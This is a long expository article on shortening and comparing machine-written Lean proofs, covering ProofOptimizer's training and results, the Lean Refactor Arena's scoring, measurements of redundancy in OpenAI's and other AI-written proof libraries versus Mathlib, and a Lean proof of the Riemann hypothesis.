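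Shortening a proof further means rewriting it, which a model has to learn to do. Few long proofs had been paired with shorter versions, so Gu and colleagues produced their own training data. They trained a model to turn written solutions into Lean outlines, usually with two to ten steps, and made each step a separate theorem. After discarding those that standard automation could prove, they had 307,000 theorems. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of them, with four attempts at each, and its proofs became the training set. Half of these proofs had more than 204 tokens, and the longest had 10,958.

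A language model with 7 billion parameters was then trained on its own successful outputs, a method known as expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote four simplifications of every proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. If the shortest valid version was at least 20% shorter than the proof it started from, the pair went into the training data. This threshold encouraged substantial rewrites over trivial trims. The next round started from the shortened proofs. From then on, the data also paired each new version with the original long proof, which gave the model examples of larger reductions.

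Gu and colleagues trained another version with reinforcement learning, after two rounds of expert iteration. If x is the original proof, y the model's attempt and |x| the number of tokens in x, the reward is

R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|) ÷ |x|

when y is valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. (The 2025 preprint prints the numerator with its sign reversed, which would punish shortening. Gu and colleagues give the correct formula in the version published in 2026.) Because the reward is relative, halving a 100-token proof earns as much as halving a 10,000-token one.

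Here is how the formula would score four attempts to shorten a 400-token proof. The lengths are invented, and the actual training compared eight attempts at a time.

| Attempt | Length | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 tokens | pass | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| F | 300 tokens | pass | 0.25 | 0 |
| G | 500 tokens | pass | 0 | −0.25 |
| H | 60 tokens | fail | 0 | −0.25 |

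Under a verdict reward, E, F and G would all have scored the same. Here, G is correct but scores the same as the failed attempt, so training discourages both equally. F gets no reinforcement despite saving 100 tokens, because it only matches the group's average. The model also can't gain by writing a short but invalid proof, since invalid proofs get no reward.

Once trained, the model shortens a proof over several rounds. In each round, it writes a batch of candidates, and the program keeps the shortest valid one as the starting point for the next. In the main experiment, Gu and colleagues ran six rounds with 64 candidates per proof and two more with 1,024.

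### From 1,097 tokens to 76

A Putnam problem from 1968 shows what the method can do. It asks for a proof that

22/7 − π = ∫₀¹ x⁴(1 − x)⁴ ÷ (1 + x²) dx.

By hand, the main step is to divide the polynomials, which turns the function inside the integral into

x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²).

Integrating the terms from 0 to 1 gives 1/7 − 2/3 + 1 − 4/3 + 4 − π, which is 22/7 − π.

The shortest proof that Goedel-Prover-V2 found has 1,097 tokens. It establishes the polynomial identity in several stages, then separately proves that the integral can be split, that the functions are continuous, and that arctan(1) = π/4 and arctan(0) = 0. ProofOptimizer's version has 76 tokens. It states the identity once for Lean to check and uses a few general-purpose tactics for the integration. It is 93% shorter, which would earn a reward of 0.93.

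Many readers would find the short version clearer, because it keeps the one step that requires an idea and drops the routine ones. Other shortened proofs are harder to defend as clearer. One miniF2F problem gives three linear equations in a, b and c and asks for a proof that abc = −56. Goedel-Prover-V2's 214-token proof derives a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7 and multiplies them. The shortened 11-token proof states only that a = −4, so a reader never sees the values of b and c.

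Many miniF2F proofs shrank to a single call to automation. For one problem about remainders, the proof became `omega`, a tactic that solves problems in whole-number arithmetic. Goedel-Prover-V2 had not found that proof in 64 attempts. Like `tauto` in the slippery-street example, such a proof shows none of the reasoning. Gu and colleagues found that dependence on strong automation was one of the faults of the long proofs, and a reward for fewer tokens can encourage it. They measured length and running time but did not test whether people understood the shortened proofs better.

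### Two ways to average the results

The experiment covered 194 miniF2F proofs and 75 PutnamBench proofs. For each problem, Gu and colleagues started from the shortest valid proof they had from Goedel-Prover-V2.

| | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original mean length | 334 tokens | 1,468 tokens |
| After the linter | 302 | 1,359 |
| After round 1 | 144 | 1,123 |
| After round 6 | 104 | 969 |
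| After round 8 | 75 | 811 |
| Fall in mean length | 78% | 45% |
| Average reduction per proof | 88% | 57% |

The last two rows differ because they give long proofs different weights. Suppose one proof shrinks from 100 tokens to 5 and another from 900 to 300. The reductions are 95% and 67%, which average 81%. But the total falls from 1,000 tokens to 305, a reduction of only 70%, because most of the text was in the proof that shrank less. Long proofs also shrank less here, because the model had trouble shortening them while keeping them correct. So a typical miniF2F proof shrank by 88%, but the whole set has 78% less text to read.

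Three of Seed-Prover's four Olympiad proofs were longer than anything in the training data, and the fourth was far longer than most of it. Gu and colleagues split each proof into lemmas, shortened each lemma's proof separately, and recombined them.

| 2025 Olympiad problem | Original length | Shortened length | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 36,478 tokens | 20,506 tokens | 43.8% |
| Problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
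| Problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| Problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

The four reductions average about 50%, and each problem took roughly 3,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. If the number of characters fell in proportion to the tokens, the proof of Problem 1 would still be about nine times as long as its informal counterpart, partly because the procedure kept every lemma. ProofOptimizer could shorten the proof of each of the 80 lemmas and theorems in Problem 1, but it couldn't drop an unnecessary one, merge two or find a better overall argument. The reductions are therefore a minimum estimate of the excess length.

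### Less variety, and repairs that add length

Reinforcement learning made the model better at shortening a proof on the first attempt, but its attempts became more alike. This table gives average reductions per proof, measured from the linted version. "Best of 32" means the program kept the shortest valid result of 32 attempts.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
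|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shortening practice | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

The last row comes from a model trained on the same proofs it had to shorten, which is legitimate because Lean checks every result and no answer key is involved. For that model, going from one attempt to 32 added less than one percentage point. The expert-iteration model was much weaker on a single attempt but reached the best PutnamBench result with 32 attempts. Gu and colleagues used the expert-iteration model for the repeated shortening, which depends on occasional unusual candidates.

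Lin and colleagues had seen the same narrowing in Goedel-Prover-V2. Late in training, the prover solved more problems on its first attempt but fewer when given 32 attempts. They restored some variety by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the starting model. Both findings agree with the mathematical analyses of GRPO, in which common successes crowd out rare ones. Adding length to the reward doesn't prevent this, because training still favors repeating whatever scores well on average.

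Gu and colleagues also tried repairing failed simplifications, but spending the same number of attempts on new simplifications worked better. When the expert-iteration model tried to shorten the test proofs, 37% of its miniF2F attempts and 73% of its PutnamBench attempts were invalid. Gu and colleagues gave these to Goedel-Prover-V2 with Lean's error messages and asked for repairs. It fixed 2,840 of the 4,564 failed miniF2F attempts, but only 76 of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best one the shortening model had already found, or 137 after linting. On PutnamBench, it fixed 613 attempts, of which 5 were shorter than the existing best, or 11 after linting. The prover had been trained to produce correct proofs, and it tended to repair them by making them longer, often longer than the originals.

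Short proofs may also be better training data. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a set of Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and another on ProofOptimizer's versions of the same proofs, which averaged 85. The second model did about 2% better on miniF2F. The gain is small, and they call the result preliminary. But if it holds up, even a developer who cares only about correctness has a reason to shorten proofs before training on them.

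*NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover that tries removing steps from each proof it finds, keeps any removal that leaves a valid proof, and only then saves the result for further training. In one representative run, it could simplify 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. The reward doesn't need to penalize length, because the model learns from examples from which some unnecessary steps have already been removed.

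### When a shorter proof takes longer to check

Token count is itself a proxy and doesn't measure checking time, but the two usually improve together. After shortening, 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs and 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs checked more than 10% faster. Among the Olympiad proofs, Problem 4 checked 1.25 times as fast and Problem 5 checked 1.81 times as fast, while the other two hardly changed.

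But some proofs became much slower to check. One miniF2F problem is to prove that two whole numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 have a sum of at least 72. Their product is 8 × 112 = 896, and if their sum were less than 72, neither could exceed 71. The original proof goes through the 71 possible values of the first number, uses `omega` to eliminate all but 28 and 32, and searches for the second number only in those two cases. ProofOptimizer removed the call to `omega`, so the shorter proof searches for the second number in all 71 cases, checking up to 5,041 pairs. Checking time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

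In another example, about the sum of a sequence, the shortened proof has Lean write out the sums term by term, which increases the checking time from 0.9 seconds to 10.8. In both cases, the deleted text had reduced the computer's work. A human reader might want that text too, since the longer proof showed how to avoid the brute-force search.

Gu and colleagues used heartbeats, Lean's unit of computation, as a substitute for running time. They repeated the shortening procedure with the same expert-iteration model, without further training, but kept the candidate with the fewest heartbeats in each round. On miniF2F, no proof now took longer to check than its original, and the number that were more than 10% faster rose from 114 to 138. Average length still fell from 334 tokens to 96, compared with 75 when length was the target. On PutnamBench, it fell to 904 tokens instead of 811.

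### Clean-up tools and agents

General-purpose language models could already shorten some proofs. In 2024, Riyaz Ahuja and three colleagues introduced ImProver, which prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite Lean proofs to improve a measure the user chose, such as length or readability. It gave the model the state of the proof between steps and relevant material from libraries. Gu and colleagues say that such methods can shorten human-written proofs but are ineffective on the long output of provers trained by reinforcement learning. As a partial test, they gave similar proof-state information to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its average reduction in proof length on a single attempt rose only from 24.3% to 26.4% on miniF2F and from 5.5% to 6.1% on PutnamBench. Models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

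Some developers routinely shorten proofs as a last step. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Its search can find several proofs of the same claim, some more efficient than others. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that, after the search ends, the system applies the linter's suggestions, tidies the tactics and uses further computation to condense the proof. *AXLE* (2026) describes a general tool that repeats simple deletions until it can find no more, and reverses any that would break the proof.

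Training Aristotle for correctness may also have favoured a feature that helps readers, namely comments in its Lean code. Its developers at first forced it to write them, but later the training signal alone was enough to keep them throughout its output. The developers conclude that comments help the model, because it can read them later in the proof, when its hidden reasoning is no longer available. That is plausible, but the comments could also have persisted because they did no harm.

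By late 2026, a competition called the Lean Refactor Arena was scoring proofs on length, checking cost and compatibility together. Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, give its formula. Suppose that the original proof has L₀ tokens and uses H₀ heartbeats, while the new one has L tokens and uses H. If the new proof also works in c of k other specified versions of Lean, its score is

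S = ⅓ × [100(1 − L/L₀) + 100(1 − H/H₀) + 100c/k].

An unchanged proof that works in every version scores 33.3. Suppose an agent replaces it with the two tokens `by grind`, which call a powerful automation tactic, and this triples the computation needed to check the proof. The length term can't exceed 100 and the heartbeat term is −200, so the score is at most 0. This formula would have penalised the slow proofs that ProofOptimizer found.

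The formula's weights still involve a choice. On one physics theorem, Rao and colleagues' submission cut the proof from 12 tokens to 6 but raised the computation needed to check it by 20%. The formula counts this as an improvement, though few maintainers would accept that increase to save six tokens.

In their system, GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model, proposes changes to a proof. The system measures each candidate in Lean and keeps it only if its total score is higher. Across the competition's 60 proofs, it reduced length by an average of 80% and the computation needed to check them by 83%. All 67 compatibility checks passed, and the model cost $2.83 per proof. Total length fell by 87%, from 85,453 tokens to 11,356. This was more than the average reduction because the long Putnam proofs shrank most, whereas in ProofOptimizer's result the total fell by less than the average.

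The biggest reductions came from new arguments. One Putnam problem asks for a proof that a collection of subsets of a finite set contains exactly half of all the subsets if every two members overlap and no other subset can be added without breaking that rule. The original proof had 294 lines and 1,754 tokens. The agent recognised the problem as a case of a theorem already in Mathlib and reduced the proof to 27 tokens. For a mathematician who knows the theorem, the short proof is also more informative, because it shows which general result the problem follows from.

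Local edits achieved much less. On a set of 15 practice problems, a program that made only small, fixed kinds of changes raised the average score from 33.3 to 43.7, while the full system reached about 92. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the system that won the competition's open-source track. Its search with a Qwen model scored 82.07, and automatic clean-up raised that only to 82.18. Like the small effect of ProofOptimizer's linter, these results suggest that most of the excess came from the proofs' approach to the problem and little from removable padding.

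The evidence for other aids is less clear. *Lean Refactor* (2026) reports that an agent shortened proofs more when it could retrieve relevant material, but Rao and colleagues found no benefit from suggesting lemmas or adding other information. Their score varied mainly with how many candidates they could afford to check. When a cheaper pricing plan nearly doubled that number, the average score rose by one point.

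These results also complicate Gu and colleagues' diagnosis. Only ten of the 60 proofs came from PutnamBench, and the rest came from five Lean repositories, where the average reduction in length ranged from 69% to 88%. Rao and colleagues say that agents write a growing share of such proofs, but they don't separate human proofs from machine proofs. If human-written proofs shrink nearly as much, we can learn little about reinforcement learning from a large reduction. A fair test would apply the same shortening procedure, with the same budget, to human and machine proofs of the same theorems.

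The competition's formula has no term for legibility, and some ways of raising the score make proofs harder to read. *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) includes strategy notes that the agent's developers used during development and removed before the final run. The notes include advice to replace several tactic lines with a single term and to eliminate any `have` statement that the proof uses only once. For the theorem about the slippery street, this would leave only `exact b (a h)` and remove the two `have` lines that help a beginner.

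## OpenAI's library of machine-written proofs compared with human libraries

Testing whether machine proofs are more wasteful than human ones requires large collections of both. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 machine-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems, along with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The Lean code spans 524 projects and about 26 million lines, eleven times as many as Mathlib.

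The proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model. It attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Most of the published results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

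Some readers complained that the proofs gave them no insight. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) described them as dense and unreadable, and called the release industrial pollution. The two computer scientists have argued since 1979 that a proof becomes knowledge only when a community of people has read and absorbed it. Three weeks before the release, Cohn (2026) had similarly argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not answers, though answers can be useful.

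Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, asked what could make a correct proof uninformative. One possibility is that the model doesn't introduce the definitions and lemmas that would let it state something once and refer back to it. The proof then repeats long passages, and the reader has to notice that they are the same. This connects legibility with compression. *Compression is all you need* (2026) makes the same connection and treats compressibility as a distinguishing feature of human mathematics. It is hard to measure whether a proof gives insight, but a program can count how often the proof repeats itself.

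### When an intermediate claim saves space

Safal Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* compares 96 of OpenAI's 524 projects with Mathlib and two human research efforts. One of these efforts proves Carleson's theorem, about the convergence of Fourier series, and the other proves that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing it. Aryal chose the 96 projects, which contain about 36,000 theorems, at random because the full library was too large for a laptop.

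The study measures proof terms, the explicit objects that Lean's kernel checks. Comparing source text would have been easier but less informative. OpenAI's text was much less predictable to a simple statistical model trained on Mathlib's text, but 76% of the difference came from the names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions, which can differ even when two proofs take exactly the same steps.

A proof term is a tree, and its size is the number of nodes. A `have` line proves an intermediate claim once, so the rest of the proof can refer to it by name. Logicians call this a cut, and in the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that one can always eliminate cuts by replacing each use of the claim with its proof. Each proof can therefore be compared with its own version without cuts, rather than with Mathlib.

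Suppose that the proof of a claim has p nodes and the main argument uses the claim u times. Without the claim, the author has to write out its proof at every use, which takes u × p nodes. With the claim, the author writes the proof once, adds one node to introduce the name, and adds one node for each reference, for a total of p + u + 1. The claim therefore saves space only if

u·p > p + u + 1, or equivalently (u − 1)p > u + 1.

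| Number of uses | Smallest proof worth naming |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 4 nodes |
| 3 | 3 nodes |
| 4 or more | 2 nodes |

By this count, a claim used only once always makes the whole proof two nodes longer, however long the claim's own proof is. Both `have` lines in the slippery-street proof state claims that are used only once.

In an invented example, a proof contains two claims. The first has a 4-node proof and is used twice, the second has a 10-node proof and is used once, and the rest of the argument has 20 nodes.

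| Version | First claim | Second claim | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | 8 | 10 | 20 | 38 |
| Both claims | 7 | 12 | 20 | 39 |
| First claim only | 7 | 10 | 20 | 37 |

A proof with both claims is larger than a proof with neither, even though the first claim saves a node. The best choice is to keep the first claim and drop the second. Aryal measures the waste as the base-2 logarithm of the actual size divided by the best size, here log₂(39/37), or about 0.076 bits. One bit of waste would mean that the proof was twice as large as necessary.

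In extreme cases, claims shorten proofs by far more than this. In 1984, the philosopher George Boolos described an argument that takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. Some proofs in Mathlib would be more than 2³⁰⁰ times as long without any of their claims. Aryal's program stores each distinct piece of these expanded proofs once and calculates how many copies there would be, instead of writing the proofs out.

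Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the programs for the study under Aryal's direction, and Aryal checked their output against mathematical theorems. According to one theorem, eliminating claims can set off a certain kind of chain reaction only if some claim has the form "if A, then B". The first measurements contradicted this theorem in more than half of the Mathlib proofs where such a reaction occurred. Since the theorem could not be wrong, the exceptions had to come from the program, and Aryal used them to find several errors in it. The corrected program's measurements agreed with the theorem in every collection.

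### Small savings and small losses

The main results cover proofs with at least ten steps.

| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with at least one claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Proofs larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Claims with exactly one use | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Average waste | 0.015 bits | 0.028 bits | 0.071 bits |

The difference in the second row is the most striking, and most of it comes from the first row, since only a proof that contains claims can be larger because of them. Among proofs that contain claims, the share that would be smaller without them is about 76% in Mathlib, 79% in the human research projects and 85% in OpenAI's library. Claims inside a proof usually make it larger whoever writes it, and OpenAI's proofs contain them far more often.

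The waste is also modest. OpenAI's proofs average 0.071 bits, which makes them about 5% larger than they would be with the best selection of their own claims, compared with 1% for Mathlib and 2% for human research. Other AI systems did worse. A machine-written proof of sphere-packing results from the company Math Inc averaged 14%.

Wasted space doesn't necessarily make a proof harder to read, either. Three quarters of the claims in Mathlib are used only once, and people presumably wrote them to break arguments into manageable steps. The extra 5% in OpenAI's proofs may be worth it if their claims also mark the important stages of an argument, but many don't. A common pattern is a claim that two quantities are equal, proved by the arithmetic tactic `omega` and used once, in the middle of a chain of equations. Readers learn little from such a claim about why the theorem is true.

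### Repetition that the author never named

The calculation so far selects only from the claims that an author wrote, so it can't detect a passage that appears five times and should have been a claim. To find such passages, Aryal removed every claim from a proof, looked for identical pieces in the result, and named each piece when doing so would make the proof shorter overall.

Suppose a proof has 100 nodes without any claims. The author's useful claims reduce it to 90, while naming all the worthwhile repetition would reduce it to 80. The author has saved log₂(100/90) = 0.15 bits out of an available log₂(100/80) = 0.32, or 47%. Aryal adds up the savings across a collection and divides by the total available.

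| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average saving by the author's claims | 0.029 bits | 0.063 bits | 0.035 bits |
| Average saving available | 0.039 bits | 0.105 bits | 0.115 bits |
| Share of available saving achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Same share, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

OpenAI's share is low because its proofs contain about three times as much removable repetition as Mathlib's, even though they save slightly more on average. Much of this repetition comes from automated tactics. When a proof calls `omega`, the tactic writes a certificate, which is a detailed proof that its answer is right, into the proof term. The certificate often repeats itself, and the author can't name a piece inside it.

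Human-written proofs have the same problem. Mathlib's proof that a particular 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1 contains 561,653 nodes when written without claims, and the author's claims don't reduce that number. Naming the repeated pieces would bring it down to 21,052. A tactic generated the repetition, so it would be unfair to blame the author.

The comparison in the last row of the table is fairer because it leaves out every proof that calls automation. The gap between OpenAI and Mathlib shrinks from 42 percentage points to 31, and the human research projects come very close to Mathlib. So OpenAI's proofs do contain more of the repetition that people catch. The consequences are still small in most cases, since naming the missed repetition could halve only 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs, against 0.1% of Mathlib's.

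These measures almost certainly underestimate how much a proof could be simplified. They count two pieces as repetition only if they are identical, but mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form and apply it to several different cases. They also take the overall argument as given, so a proof can be perfectly organised by Aryal's standard and still use a roundabout argument. *UnderPar* (Chen, 2026) reports an average cut in length of 74% in the Lean Refactor Arena, where agents can replace the whole argument. That competition used different proofs and measured length in tokens of text, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result fits the earlier evidence that the choice of argument matters more than padding.

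### Length, automation and human research

The typical theorem takes 27 steps to prove in OpenAI's library and 18.5 in Mathlib (medians across projects). Aryal attributes most of the difference to automation, which appears in 21% of the proofs in OpenAI's library and 4% of those in Mathlib. Among proofs without automation, a randomly chosen OpenAI project still has longer proofs than a randomly chosen Mathlib project 73% of the time, compared with 87% for all proofs.

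This kind of length is nearly invisible in the source code, where a call to `omega` is a single word. Shortening the source can even make the proof term larger, as may happen when ProofOptimizer replaces a spelled-out argument with a call to automation.

The human research projects complicate the picture further.

| Median across projects | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
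| Assumptions never used | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |

Human researchers working towards a particular theorem look about the same as OpenAI's model on proof length and unused assumptions. Comparing the model only with Mathlib would miss this and make long proofs with unnecessary assumptions seem specific to machines. Only the number of claims still differs noticeably. However, the human evidence is thin, with 11 projects from two efforts, compared with 1,193 from Mathlib.

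Aryal also compared the overall mix of steps in each collection, with names stripped out. OpenAI's mix was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library. Reducing each automation certificate to a single step lowered that figure to 3.7, and lowered the figure for the human research projects from 1.8 to 1.1, which is no more than chance would produce. OpenAI's proofs look distinctive by this measure, but it doesn't control for subject, and a library with more inequalities will contain more steps about inequalities.

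The choice of tools can also distort such comparisons. Mathlib recently replaced `omega` with `lia`, a newer tactic that does the same job, while OpenAI's library still uses `omega`. If Aryal had counted these as different steps, the measured distance between the libraries would have risen from 280 bits to 316 without any difference in the mathematics.

### Four other machine-written libraries

OpenAI's projects each aim at a particular result, whereas Mathlib is a reference library for others to build on. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) made a closer comparison by choosing machine-written libraries that, like Mathlib, cover broad areas. They compared four of these, none of them OpenAI's, with Mathlib and two smaller human-written libraries, CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics. One of the four, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines.

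They measured the source code, focusing on whether other people could reuse it. They counted the claims inside each proof, which nothing outside the proof can refer to. They also measured the share of declarations (theorems, definitions and the like) that the author marked as private, which prevents other files from using them, and the share that are instances. An instance registers an object with Lean as a member of a general family. For example, once someone has registered the integers as a ring, every theorem about rings applies to them automatically.

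| Library | Claims per theorem | Theorems with a claim | Private | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.21 | 10% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| CSLib | 0.31 | 15% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| PhysLib | 0.64 | 21% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Mathlib's one-off proofs | 0.89 | 31% | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| FormalFrontier (AI) | 0.81 | 25% | 17.2% | 2.7% |
| Tau Ceti (AI) | 0.89 | 30% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| CSLib Frontier (AI) | 1.61 | 37% | 18.7% | 0.8% |
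| Atlas (AI) | 3.22 | 49% | 37.1% | 1.2% |

The machine-written libraries also have longer proofs, with medians of 22 to 49 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 in the three human-written libraries. The best-matched pair is probably CSLib and CSLib Frontier, which cover the same subject. The AI library has about five times as many claims per theorem as the human one, and its median proof is 34 tokens long, compared with 12. But it is much larger and has a different aim.

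The fourth row, which covers the Mathlib community's separate archive of proofs and counterexamples that nobody expects to build on, matters most for explaining these differences. People write and review the archive's proofs, but it contains as many claims per theorem as Tau Ceti. Someone who only needs to prove one result has little reason to state each step as a separate, named, general lemma. So a large part of what looks like a machine style may come from having a single goal, whether the author is a person or a model.

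Asher and Pellegrino also have some evidence against this explanation. Theorems that other declarations use contain more claims on average than final theorems, which nothing else uses. The averages are 3.47 against 2.17 in Atlas and 0.28 against 0.09 in Mathlib. If the extra claims came from aiming at particular results, one might expect to find them mostly in the final theorems. This doesn't settle the matter, because an author with one target may write every supporting lemma just as hastily as the final theorem.

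A library's purpose explains the other two columns much less well. In the archive, 3.3% of declarations are private and 6.4% are instances, both well within the range of the human-written libraries. The machine-written libraries mark at least 14% of their declarations as private and have at most 3.2% instances. They also give about half of their theorems three or more arguments that users must supply by hand, compared with 19% in the archive. These choices barely affect whether a proof passes, but they make the results harder for others to use.

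Direct evidence on reuse is less clear. Declarations used exactly once make up 61% of the text in Atlas and 51% in CSLib Frontier, against 31% in Mathlib. But they make up 42% in Tau Ceti and 37% in FormalFrontier, about the same as the 43% in PhysLib and 36% in CSLib. The comparison also doesn't adjust for subject, although Mathlib's own areas range from 0.03 to 0.52 claims per theorem, a factor of 17.

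### What could explain the differences

Both studies compare finished proofs whose authors differed in training, purpose, tools and supervision all at once, so neither isolates the effect of the reward. We can't attribute the structure of OpenAI's proofs to a correctness-only reward without at least knowing that OpenAI used one, and its announcement doesn't describe the model's training. OpenAI calls the model an internal frontier model and provides estimates of computing costs, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't say what the reward measured or whether length or clarity played any part in it.

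Also, the model that found an argument may not have written the Lean code. The announcement links to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a solution that the company's internal system had found a month earlier. OpenAI used a different model, GPT-6 Astra, to translate that proof into Lean, according to a passage that Willison quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). For an earlier release in August, OpenAI's staff helped with the Lean versions, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. If OpenAI divided the work in a similar way in October, Aryal's figures describe the translator's style at least as much as that of the model that solved the problems.

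A verdict reward is still plausibly part of the cause. It gives a model no reason to replace two similar passages with one lemma, and it would favour intermediate claims if they helped proofs pass. They probably do help, because a claim splits a hard step into easier ones and lets Lean's error messages show which part failed. But a model that had learned only by imitation might write many claims for the same reason. Small details of a reward can also affect structure directly, as when ByteDance penalised Seed-Prover for not stating lemmas first.

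Comparing Mathlib with the human research projects gives a rough idea of how much purpose could explain. The share of proofs that are larger with their claims than without them is 13% in Mathlib, 26% in human research and 40% in OpenAI's library, so the two human groups differ by about half of the gap between Mathlib and OpenAI. For missed repetition, the corresponding figures without automation are 86%, 82% and 55%, and the two human groups differ by only 4 of the 31 points. Purpose therefore seems to explain a good deal of the excess claims but little of the missed repetition, though the evidence comes from just 11 human projects.

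Age is a weaker explanation. Contributors have spent years reorganising Mathlib, but CSLib and PhysLib are also newer than Mathlib, and both have fewer claims per theorem than any of the four machine-written libraries. In Aryal's comparison of text, the parts of human research projects intended for Mathlib were just as predictable as Mathlib itself. They already followed its conventions before any long period of maintenance, although this result comes from only two projects and mostly reflects naming choices.

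Review is harder to separate from authorship because Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even when AI tools drafted some of it, and AI-generated if it had little or no line-by-line review. Their comparison is as much between reviewed and unreviewed code as between people and machines. Review can take a lot of work. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, Joseph Myers considered the possibility that half the work on a Mathlib contribution comes after its author submits it. Reviewers can ask for changes that would reduce these gaps, such as moving a claim into its own lemma or making a private result available to other files.

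Reviewers push human authors to write legibly, as a reward for legibility might push a model. People who contribute to Mathlib know that passing the kernel isn't enough, and presumably write differently as a result. The fairest human counterpart to an unreviewed machine proof would therefore be a first draft by someone who expected no review. Mathlib's public development history allows part of this comparison, because it preserves many contributions as first submitted. If those drafts resembled the machine-written libraries, review would explain most of the difference. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would still need to train two otherwise identical models, one of them with a reward that also depended on how well it organised its proofs.

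## The Riemann hypothesis proof: from 17 million lines to 76,000

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis allows a closer comparison than whole libraries do. Within a week of its release in November 2026, the proof existed in a very long version and a much shorter one. Both proved the same theorems, and Anthropic's AI model Claude helped write both.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about seven times as much code as Mathlib, but no paper. He proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it to a wider family of functions. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

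### Accepted within a day

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported the same evening that every file compiled and passed Lean's kernel. The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels also accepted the whole proof, which filled 61.6 gigabytes in the format they read. One took 28 minutes on a large machine and the other took just over three minutes.

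People still had to confirm that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. Alpöge had made that easier by proving Mathlib's own statement, which experts had vetted before he had a proof. Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file, and two programs confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

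The formal statement needed vetting. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that an early formulation depended on the value Lean assigns to the zeta function at the one point where the function is undefined. Nobody had chosen that value, and if it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians showed that it is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

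### Why deleting code barely helped

About two hundred volunteers merged files and removed declarations to shrink the code, leaving 47,885 files and 14.6 million lines, a cut of 16%. A project called rh-trim tried to delete everything the final theorems didn't use. It could remove at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to a Chinese news report by Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

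Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Pruned or Rewritten?*, measured how much more the volunteers could have deleted. They mapped 16 million dependencies in the volunteers' version and traced them back from the five main theorems. The theorems depended, directly or indirectly, on 95% of the declarations. Deleting the rest would have removed 2.8% of the lines that declarations occupied. Together with the volunteers' earlier cuts, this would have left about 82% of the original.

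Even this may be too optimistic. A tactic can refer to a lemma by name without the lemma appearing in the compiled proof, so a declaration can look unused when it isn't. Takamatsu and colleagues report that deleting 114 apparently unused declarations from a later, shorter version of the proof stopped the code from compiling in 111 cases.

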